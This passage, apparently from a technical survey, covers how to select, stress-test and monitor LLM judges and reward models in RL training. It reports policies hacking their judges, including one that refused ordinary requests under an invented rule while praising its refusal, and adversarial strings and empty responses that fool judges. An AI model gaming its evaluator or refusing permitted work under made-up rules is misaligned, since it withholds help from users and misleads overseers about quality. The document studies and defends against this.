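Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the correlations based on the published figures are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. All six are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, so accuracy may be a reasonable guide for comparing closely related judges but a poor one for comparing judges from different model families. The fidelity measure also relies on Gemini, which both wrote the reference explanations and checked the reasoning, though its checks mostly agreed with people's on a sample of 53 verdicts.

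Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14B judge this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded the judge only if both its verdict and its reasoning were right, that share fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7 on their tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge and 53.9 before training.

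### What a benchmark score predicts

A benchmark can predict a judge's performance well in one use and poorly in another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which the judge mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four. They first tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection, using 16 responses from a fixed model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

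They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The starting policy was Tülu 3 8B without any preference training, and it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by their starting model and by whether their training prompts matched the policy's.

| Starting model of the reward model | Training prompts | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
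| Tülu 3 8B | Matching | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, poor on purpose | Matching | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Different | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Matching, at least in part | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was the best of the 17 at best-of-N selection, but PPO with it left the policy at 54.5, close to its starting score. A reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark produced the best policy, at 60.7. Among the nine reward models in the top row, a higher benchmark score didn't lead to a better policy. The benchmark was still useful for ruling out the three poor reward models.

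Shared lineage, meaning that the judge and the policy come from the same post-trained model, seems to matter a great deal here. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct have the same base model and differ only in post-training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a new reward model with the data and settings of a high-scoring one, starting from a model in the policy's own lineage, rather than use the high-scoring model itself. The result comes from one policy and only three reward models from outside its lineage. Lineage also can't explain the reversal in the creative-writing study, where every judge and policy came from the Qwen3 family.

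Other groups have found similar gaps. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) concludes from repeated experiments that reward-model benchmarks don't accurately predict how a trained policy will perform. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for individual users' preferences and compares its ranking of six reward models with the ranking of the policies they trained. The rank correlation was 0.37, higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about half the time.

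Harm-aware accuracy, the measure from Shang and colleagues that does not penalize harmless errors, is usually a better guide but can also be weak. Test loss can mislead too. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a reward model with heavy adversarial training had a worse test loss than the ordinary one but trained better policies.

A larger judge is often a safer choice. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores from a 7B reward model tended to rise because the policy's responses got longer, while a 72B reward model kept their length much more stable and gave the best chat results. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among thinking judges, though, the 8B did slightly better than the 14B.

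### Score differences among the policy's own responses

Because GRPO learns from score differences, a judge that ranks every response correctly can still be a poor teacher if those differences are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses:

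$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

They prove a lower limit on the time policy gradient needs to improve the policy by a given amount, and this limit is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. In the earlier GRPO example, the scores 7, 5, 5, 3 and 5.1, 5.0, 5.0, 4.9 rank the responses identically, but their variances are 2 and 0.005, so the lower limit is about seven times higher for the second set.

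Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8B policy and a large reward model as the gold evaluator. They trained five reward models on different mixes of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They also made a "compressed" copy of the gold evaluator, which ranks responses identically but gives them more similar scores. The table shows four of these seven reward sources on a common scale.

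| Source of the rewards | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold evaluator | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed evaluator improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The negative correlation arises partly from including the compressed evaluator, and Razin and colleagues note that it doesn't hold for every set of reward models.

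High variance speeds up training but does not make the judge accurate. In the first few passes, one imperfect reward model worked better than the gold evaluator, but in longer runs true quality levelled off sooner with imperfect models and could decline. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. The best reward model also differed between policies, so a judge that worked well for one policy needs to be tested again for another.

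GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the scores but can also amplify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the responses to one prompt have a variance of 0.01 in true quality and 0.09 in noise. About 90% of the variation in the advantages is then noise, yet after the division this prompt counts as much as one whose responses clearly differ in quality. In that paper, leaving out the division improved the quality and diversity of the responses.

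*GOPO* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, using only the ranks of the scores, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns the order of responses more reliably than the size of the gaps between them. It also beat GRPO. But ranks give a near tie the same weight as a clear win, which is a problem if the judge decides near ties by chance. Neither method is likely to suit every judge, so a test should include the same formula that training will use to turn verdicts into rewards.

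If all the scores in a group are equal, GRPO learns nothing from it. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore measures the share of prompts on which the scores differ. If a pass/fail judge has a 90% chance of accepting each response, all eight responses in a group get the same score about 43% of the time. Finer scales can still produce ties. Malik and colleagues found that language models rating responses from 1 to 10 often gave several of them the same number.

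The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three ways of getting rewards from a language model judge to train Beam, an open-weight model. When the judge rated each response separately, the rewards in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Rewards computed from the judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind its choice, were nearly the maximum even for trivial differences. Using only the judge's verdicts from pairwise comparisons worked best.

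### Consistency across orderings

A benchmark can hide a pairwise judge's order bias if it doesn't balance the order of the responses. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8% on one instruction-following test with the responses in one order and 29.6% with the order reversed. The two scores average 52.7%, which is little better than guessing.

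Order bias also affects what the policy learns. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) compared judging each pair of images in one order with judging it in both orders, using an image-generation model. With one order, the first image won 62.5% of the comparisons. Earlier images in a group always came first, so they received higher rewards regardless of quality. After GRPO training, the model trained with one-order judging had a win rate 3.84 points lower than the model trained with both orders. In best-of-8 selection, one-order judging was 16.4 points behind because the bias directly affects which image wins. In GRPO, the bias mostly adds noise because an image's position in the group is unrelated to its content.

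To avoid judging each pair in both orders, Beam's developers compared every response in a group with the same anchor response and kept the order fixed for each prompt. The judge's position bias then favours or penalizes the whole group equally and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This works only if the bias is moderate, because a judge that nearly always picks the first response will give the whole group the same verdict, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

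### Speed and cost

The number of judge calls depends on how the responses are compared.

| Method | Calls for 8 responses | Calls for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each response separately | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each with one reference | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each with one reference, both orders | 16 | 32 |
| Compare all pairs | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |

Some developers compare all pairs despite the computation required. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does so with a 235-billion-parameter judge that reasons before each verdict. *IRPM* (2026) uses less computation by training a judge on pairs so that it can rate responses one at a time.

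Using a single reference limits the computation needed, but *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that the rewards then depend on that reference. If the reference beats the policy 95% of the time, all eight responses in a group lose in about 66% of cases, and those groups provide no training signal. A reference that was useful at the start can also become too easy to beat as the policy improves. In *RRC* (2026), which turns a judge's rankings into rewards, results improved with more anchor responses and with more computation per judgment. A team with a fixed budget can use it for a larger judge, longer reasoning or more comparisons, and should test the combination it can run at every training step.

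### A selection procedure

Accuracy on a static benchmark is good enough to remove clearly poor judges from the shortlist, but small differences among the top judges shouldn't decide the choice. Accuracy should be averaged over both orders of the responses and broken down by type of prompt. The shortlist should include a judge from the policy's own lineage if possible. If the team trains its own judge, the shortlist should include an earlier checkpoint as well as the final one. For judges that write their reasoning, the team can check a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the reasons are also correct.

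**Testing on fresh policy outputs.** The next step is to sample eight responses from the policy for each of about 500 training prompts. People, or a stronger judge from another model family, then label one pair per prompt, which is enough to estimate the judge's accuracy to within about four percentage points. Adding responses from a late checkpoint of an earlier online run shows how the judge handles a policy that training has already changed.

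| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | Much lower than on the benchmark |
| Spread of scores within each group | Differences no larger than those between repeated judgments of the same response |
| Share of groups with identical scores | A large share, or one that grows with later checkpoints |
| Verdicts that change with the order | Many changes, or one position winning far more than half the time |
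| Time to judge one full batch | The policy's training has to wait for the judge |

The pilot runs for the two or three best judges should all start from the same policy and use the same prompts, with the planned training method, reward formula and drift penalty. The strength of the penalty has a large effect. In one set of runs by Raychev and colleagues, lowering its coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. A pilot with a stronger penalty than the real run would also give the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge.

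A pilot can be too short to show a decline in the policy's gold rating. With the 4B thinking judge, the 8B policy reached its best gold rating at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run. A 100-step pilot would have missed every decline. A pilot with a small policy could also have made the judge look safer than it was for the larger ones. If the team can't run a full-length pilot for every candidate judge, it can stop the clearly worse runs early and extend the others.

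As with offline labels, the evaluator used to compare peak and final quality should come from a different model family than the training judge, and it shouldn't have learned from the same labels. It should make more than the 80 comparisons used in the Qwen3-235B check, which leave an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way. People should also read some of the responses. A simple count of repeated opening lines would have caught the problem in the creative-writing runs.

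Single checkpoints are too noisy to compare judges by the policies they train. Raychev and colleagues compared policies trained with a fine-tuned 4B thinking judge and with the same model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge's policy led 577 to 414 at step 450 but trailed 502 to 542 at step 460. Averaging results across several neighbouring checkpoints gives a steadier comparison. Picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is, so the team should choose it on one set of prompts and measure it on another.

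Peak quality matters most if the team will evaluate checkpoints throughout the real run and can stop or go back to an earlier one. If it plans to train for a fixed number of steps, final quality matters more, so a judge with a slightly lower peak and a smaller decline is the better choice. With Beam's first training recipe, quality peaked early and then fell sharply because the policy had learned to exploit the judge. A second recipe soon stopped producing gains. With the final recipe, ratings on held-out prompts rose throughout training and ended higher than in any earlier run.

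## Testing an online judge against adversarial outputs

### How training turns a policy into an adversary

As an online policy keeps sampling, training reinforces whatever responses the judge scores highly, including those that score highly because of the judge's errors. The policy can therefore act as an adversary without any intention to deceive the judge.

Online training searches widely enough to find rare responses that exploit the judge. If the starting policy writes some type of response once in 100,000 tries, that type will appear about 12 times in a run of 1.2 million responses, even if training never makes it more common. A fixed test set of 1,000 responses has only a 1% chance of containing one. An elaborate exploit can also develop in steps. If a sentence of self-praise raises the score by half a point, it can become more common first, and later samples can add to it.

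Adversarial outputs can look ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen policies with GRPO on grade-school maths problems. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. With a 3B judge and a 0.5B policy, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one wrong answer that the judge accepted, every step was right except the final sum. None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised average accuracy by more than four points. When training rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by about five points, but the 0.5B policy showed no clear gain.

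### A gold evaluator that missed the hacking

Liu and colleagues ran a much longer test, with up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to a wide range of chat prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation, and were then trained further with GRPO. The researchers used the judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

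Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge had badly hacked it by the end. Most of these policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it.

With the distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers then read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text that praised its own refusal. In one example, the gold evaluator treated the invented rule as real and gave the response 9 out of 9.

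The same policy scored 90% on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a public chat benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. That put it ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but it scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise 8B reasoning judge scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, also by writing adversarial outputs. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, so the exploit carried over to a new evaluator. Both evaluators come from OpenAI, however, and one from an unrelated company might have caught the exploit, as people who read the responses did.

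The judges' agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed responses did not reveal their vulnerability to adversarial outputs. Agreement is measured with a coefficient where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Showed similar hacking |
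| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Showed similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Showed similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more than the distilled 4B judge did, but the policies trained with it ended with much lower gold scores. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained with them had opposite results.

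Several obvious remedies failed. The rubrics in the table, which are lists of criteria that the gold evaluator wrote for each prompt, made the 14B judge more accurate but didn't stop the hacking. The researchers also tested a drift penalty with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, but none of the four strengths they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, stopped the hacking. The judging prompt already included a rule to mark down adversarial content. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target the pattern they had found, but the gold evaluator still missed the pattern.

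These results don't show that reasoning judges resist hacking. The Llama policy exploited its reasoning judge too, but the gold evaluator had the same weakness and so scored the policy as improving. Distillation may have copied that weakness to the judge along with the evaluator's reasoning. That would explain why the judges trained with GRPO alone produced policies to which the gold evaluator gave low scores.

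### Why two studies rank reasoning judges differently

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their creative-writing experiments, where answer-only judges usually trained better policies than thinking judges. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the reasoning judges | GRPO on verdicts | Distillation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO |
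| Output of the judge | Which of two responses is better | Mostly a score from 0 to 9 |
| Training of the policy | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |
| Domain | Creative writing | General chat prompts |
| Gold evaluator | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on readers' votes, no reasoning | gpt-oss-120b, long reasoning |

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained could explain much of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges most resemble Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges, which the policies also hacked. Both studies therefore suggest that teaching a judge to reason by rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough to protect it from hacking. Raychev and colleagues couldn't have distilled their gold evaluator's reasoning, because it doesn't write any. They tried distilling reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B into a 4B judge, but that judge reached only 64.7% accuracy,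 compared with 83.2% for GRPO.

The gold evaluators could explain the rest. In each study, the judges that performed better had the same format as the gold evaluator. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their original models when they score unfamiliar text. A gold evaluator built in the same way might share those preferences and overrate the policy trained with such a judge. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold evaluator with its own untuned version on early and late policy outputs, but they haven't run this test.

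Run length probably matters as well. Liu and colleagues scored at least seven times as many responses as the other study did, so their policies had more chances to find an exploit. The answer-only judges in the other study might also have failed in a longer run.

Neither study can show whether reasoning itself makes a judge safer. The creative-writing runs still give reason to be cautious about relying on a judge's static accuracy. The runs by Liu and colleagues show that small non-reasoning judges fail in long GRPO training and that policies can mislead a much stronger evaluator.

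A third study doesn't settle the matter. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. Their judges gave a verdict on each rubric criterion, with a critique before it, after it or not at all. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. With a weak 3B judge, this order was best or tied for best in all eight settings, but with a stronger judge the results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can pull its verdict in the wrong direction. They also found that having the stronger judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, lowered its accuracy in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Their evaluator was again gpt-oss-120b, so the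 gains need the same caution.

### Responses with no useful content

The easiest robustness test to run is to give the judge responses that deserve no credit, such as an empty response, one with only punctuation or a generic opening line, or an answer to a different prompt. If the judge accepts these, the policy can exploit it very easily.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test of judges against adversarial outputs after a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no reasoning, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. The researchers then tried ten contentless responses on five sets of questions. The judges could see the correct answer, so they should have rejected these responses easily.

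| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a 7B judge trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |

On ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, so a normal accuracy test would have missed its false acceptances of adversarial outputs. Larger models weren't reliably better. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and few false acceptances, while the 32B and 72B models had more false acceptances. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are a reason to test a current judge but don't show how well it will do.

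The wording of the judge's prompt matters here too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested small models as judges of stories, pairing each intact story with scrambled text. A version of OLMo-2 picked the intact story 98% of the time when asked which was "better", but only 47% of the time when asked which was "more creative". For a version of Zephyr, the figures were 98% and 40%. A team that wants creative writing might easily ask the judge which text is "more creative".

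A harder version of the test adds worthless text to a wrong answer. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used an automated search to find short, natural-looking strings that make judges accept wrong answers. When a string replaced the whole response, at least one string in the collection worked on more than 90% of the questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. A typical single string worked about 30% of the time. When the researchers instead added the string to the end of the wrong solution, the average success rate was 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialized maths judge, 28% for Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. Replacing the response exposes weaknesses more easily, but adding to it is closer to what a policy that still attempts the task would write.

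A small test can miss rare errors. If a judge rejects all of 1,000 contentless responses, its true acceptance rate for such responses could still be as high as 0.3%. The test should therefore cover many classes of bad response and every major type of prompt.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A robust judge should rank two responses the same way after the same harmless change is made to both. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered a standard benchmark for reward models in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and different layouts. Some changes were deliberately misleading, such as code comments that praise the worse program. All ten leading models they tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance on certain changes. In the maths questions, correct and incorrect answers had always used different layouts. Swapping the layouts reduced one model's accuracy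 from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the usual way.

| Type of prompt | Usual training, original → changed | Extra penalty, original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
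| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the changes in every row, including for kinds of change that weren't in training. But it also lowered accuracy on the original benchmark by two to six points. On safety prompts, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate than the one trained without it, even on the changed responses. Its accuracy dropped less only because it started lower. A team should therefore compare accuracy on the changed responses as well as the size of the drop. When the researchers used the two models to select better outputs for alignment, the outputs obtained with the robust model won up to 59% of comparisons.

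This test measures consistency, so it can't detect a judge that is consistently wrong. A judge that always rewards self-praise will pass if the rewrite keeps the self-praise.

### Training a policy to break the judge

Fixed tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to include, but training a trial policy against the judge can find others. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to write responses that the reward model under test scored highly and a second reward model scored low. When the two models disagreed strongly in this way, the response was usually bad.

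The method succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. For instance, they gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. In a controlled experiment with a gold evaluator, the method succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while an ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps succeeded on only 8%. Such a trial is therefore a sensitive way to look for errors, but its success rate greatly overstates how often a normal run would exploit them.

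The search also depends on the second reward model, because the adversarial policy earns little reward for a kind of response that both models overrate. Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator missed their policy's exploit for a similar reason. The second model should therefore come from a different family than the first, and people should read a sample of the responses the search finds.

The adversarial search finds errors the judge can make, and an ordinary pilot run shows which of them the policy is likely to reach during training. Weakening the drift penalty, using a larger policy or training for more steps can make the pilot a harder test of the judge than the planned run.

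### What the defences achieve

**Augmented negatives** are bad responses added to the judge's training data with the label "wrong". Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 contentless opening sentences to the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM, the 7B judge in the table above. The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It agreed with people about as well as before. Most of its advantage over GPT-4o came from the original training, since Multi-sub RM already accepted only 1.1%.

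The gain mostly disappeared on new strings. When Li and colleagues tested the two judges with their own collection of strings, Master-RM accepted 2–10% of wrong answers and Multi-sub RM accepted 2–11%. Neither judge accepted any wrong answers when the string followed a wrong solution. Augmented negatives can thus remove one class of error while leaving others almost unchanged.

The variety of adversarial strings used in training matters more than their number. Li and colleagues trained defences for Omni-Judge using one collection of 265 strings. Before training, the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers with strings from other model families. The rate was 32% after training on strings sampled without regard to type, but 10% when nine types were given equal weight. Filtering suspicious text out of the responses reduced Omni-Judge's rate from 30% to 1%, but reduced Qwen3-30B's only from 98% to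 95%, because ordinary words misled that judge too.

For adversarial training, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 responses from their search to the reward model's training data, pairing each with an ordinary response labeled as better. They retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks, and policies could train for three times as many steps before hacking appeared. The method needs no new human labels, but every round requires another reinforcement learning run and another reward model. The retrained model has been shown to resist only this search, and longer policy training could still lead to hacking.

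Li and colleagues tested a hardened judge in GRPO runs with a 0.5B policy. With the original Qwen3-30B judge, five of ten runs on competition maths ended with at least 200 wrongly accepted responses. With the hardened judge, none did, and the average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42. On easier maths problems, failed runs fell from three in ten to zero. Most of the responses the original judge wrongly accepted were empty. On the competition problems, about 12% of the responses the hardened judge accepted were still wrong.

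**Ensembles and repeated judgments.** An ensemble combines several judges, for example by averaging their scores or lowering the score when they disagree. Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles slowed hacking but didn't prevent it. Their own measurements suggest why. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so a penalty for disagreement would mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary responses.

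Asking one judge to reason and taking the majority of five verdicts is even less dependable. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of contentless responses from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better on maths, where the judge only has to compare the response with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school problems. It fell only from 62% to 50% on more general reasoning questions, which the judge often needs to see anyway.

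### Whether robustness belongs to the judge alone

In Wang's experiments, the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge accepted 99% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers late in training, the 3B judge 86% and the 7B judge 47%. Size didn't fully explain the differences, since two judges of similar size from other families accepted 76% and 89%. Judges that better separated right from wrong answers at the start were generally exploited less deeply (correlation −0.69).

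Wang's results don't fit well with some researchers' expectation that hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. The gap was larger between a 0.5B policy and its 3B judge than between a 1.5B policy and its 7B judge, but the 0.5B policy brought its judge halfway to accepting every wrong answer in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 1.5B policy. The experiment covered only 12 combinations of judge and policy, so it can't rule out some effect of the gap.

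Two results from Li and colleagues show why testing the judge alone isn't enough. Omni-Judge accepted more than 96% of wrong maths answers in a test where any string could replace the response. Yet online training with it didn't collapse, because the 0.5B policy never found the strings that worked. Another judge, General-Verifier, accepted almost none in the same test, but all five training runs that used it collapsed. The policy had learned to write unfinished solutions, and the judge filled in the missing answer and accepted them. Zhao and colleagues had found that General-Verifier accepted a blank response to 67% of competition maths problems, so its apparent robustness also depended on how it was tested.

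Stronger policies don't have a consistent effect. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with the same 4B thinking judge, and the larger ones began to decline earlier. In Li and colleagues' runs, the 7B policy exploited the unhardened judge less on average than the 0.5B policy did, partly because it could solve more of the problems. A stronger policy may find exploits sooner, but it is also more able to earn high scores without them.

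Training length can also change the result of the test. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 600, they would have missed the rapid rise in gold scores that led them to the invented rules. Robustness therefore depends on the policy, training method and number of steps as well as the judge, because they determine which of the judge's errors the policy learns to exploit. Even with the same policy, a judge that passes a 500-step trial needs monitoring if the run continues past step 500.

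## Checking and updating the judge during training

A fixed judge can become less accurate during online training because the policy's responses keep changing. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tracked how often a fixed reward model picked the better of two fresh responses as training went on. Its accuracy declined, falling to about 50% on some tasks, no better than chance. A team therefore has to keep checking the judge on new responses throughout training.

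### Signs of reward hacking

| Sign | What it can mean | Harmless explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores near the maximum | The policy has found something the judge always accepts | The prompts have become easy | Have an independent judge score the same responses |
| Growing length | The judge rewards extra material whatever its value | The task needs fuller answers | Count responses that hit the token limit, and compare responses of similar length |
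| Repeated openings or headings | One template scores well on every prompt | A habit that doesn't affect quality | Read what follows the opening |
| Falling diversity | The policy is settling on one kind of response | The policy is surer of good answers | Sample several responses to the same prompt |
| Training judge's score rises while an independent judge's score falls | The policy is exploiting the training judge | The independent judge dislikes a real improvement | Ask people to compare an early and a late checkpoint |

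In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw all of these signs when they trained a Qwen3-8B policy with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini, the training judge, scored the responses against a rubric for each prompt. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Late responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late response to a scientific question hit the length limit.

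A near-maximum score is weak evidence by itself. Late in the science runs, the training reward averaged 94.8% for the ordinary policy and 95.7% for one trained with a partial remedy, but Claude scored the two at 50.4% and 57.4%. A sudden jump is more informative. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a fixed judge's scores rose sharply to nearly 1.0 around step 120, as the policy's accuracy on a maths benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52%.

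Entropy, the policy's average uncertainty about the next token, is a common measure of diversity. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, entropy averaged 0.295 over steps 300–600 for the ordinary policy and 0.347 for the one with the remedy. Claude's score had already peaked by then, so low entropy may be a late warning sign.

Drift from the starting policy is a poor way to detect that a policy is exploiting the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can exploit a rare feature with little effect on the total KL divergence. Suppose the starting policy adds a certain sentence to 1% of its responses and the trained policy adds it to all of them. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only ln(100), or about 4.6, while the ordinary DPO models in the earlier summarization experiments reached 45 and 69.

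The gap between two judges needs careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where r_true is true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Reward hacking is growth in the average B during training. A second judge has its own bias B′, so the average gap between the judges is B − B′. If both biases stay constant, so does the gap, and both scores follow true quality up or down. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the gap's size and watch for the two scores moving in opposite directions. This can still mislead if the second judge's bias changes with the policy. If both biases grow together, the gap shows nothing.

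A team that uses a rubric can measure exploitation more directly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous check and calculated the share that three strong judges from different companies all rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. If some prompts have known answers, the team can also check the judge's verdicts against them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines hacking as a fall in a frozen judge's agreement with an answer checker.

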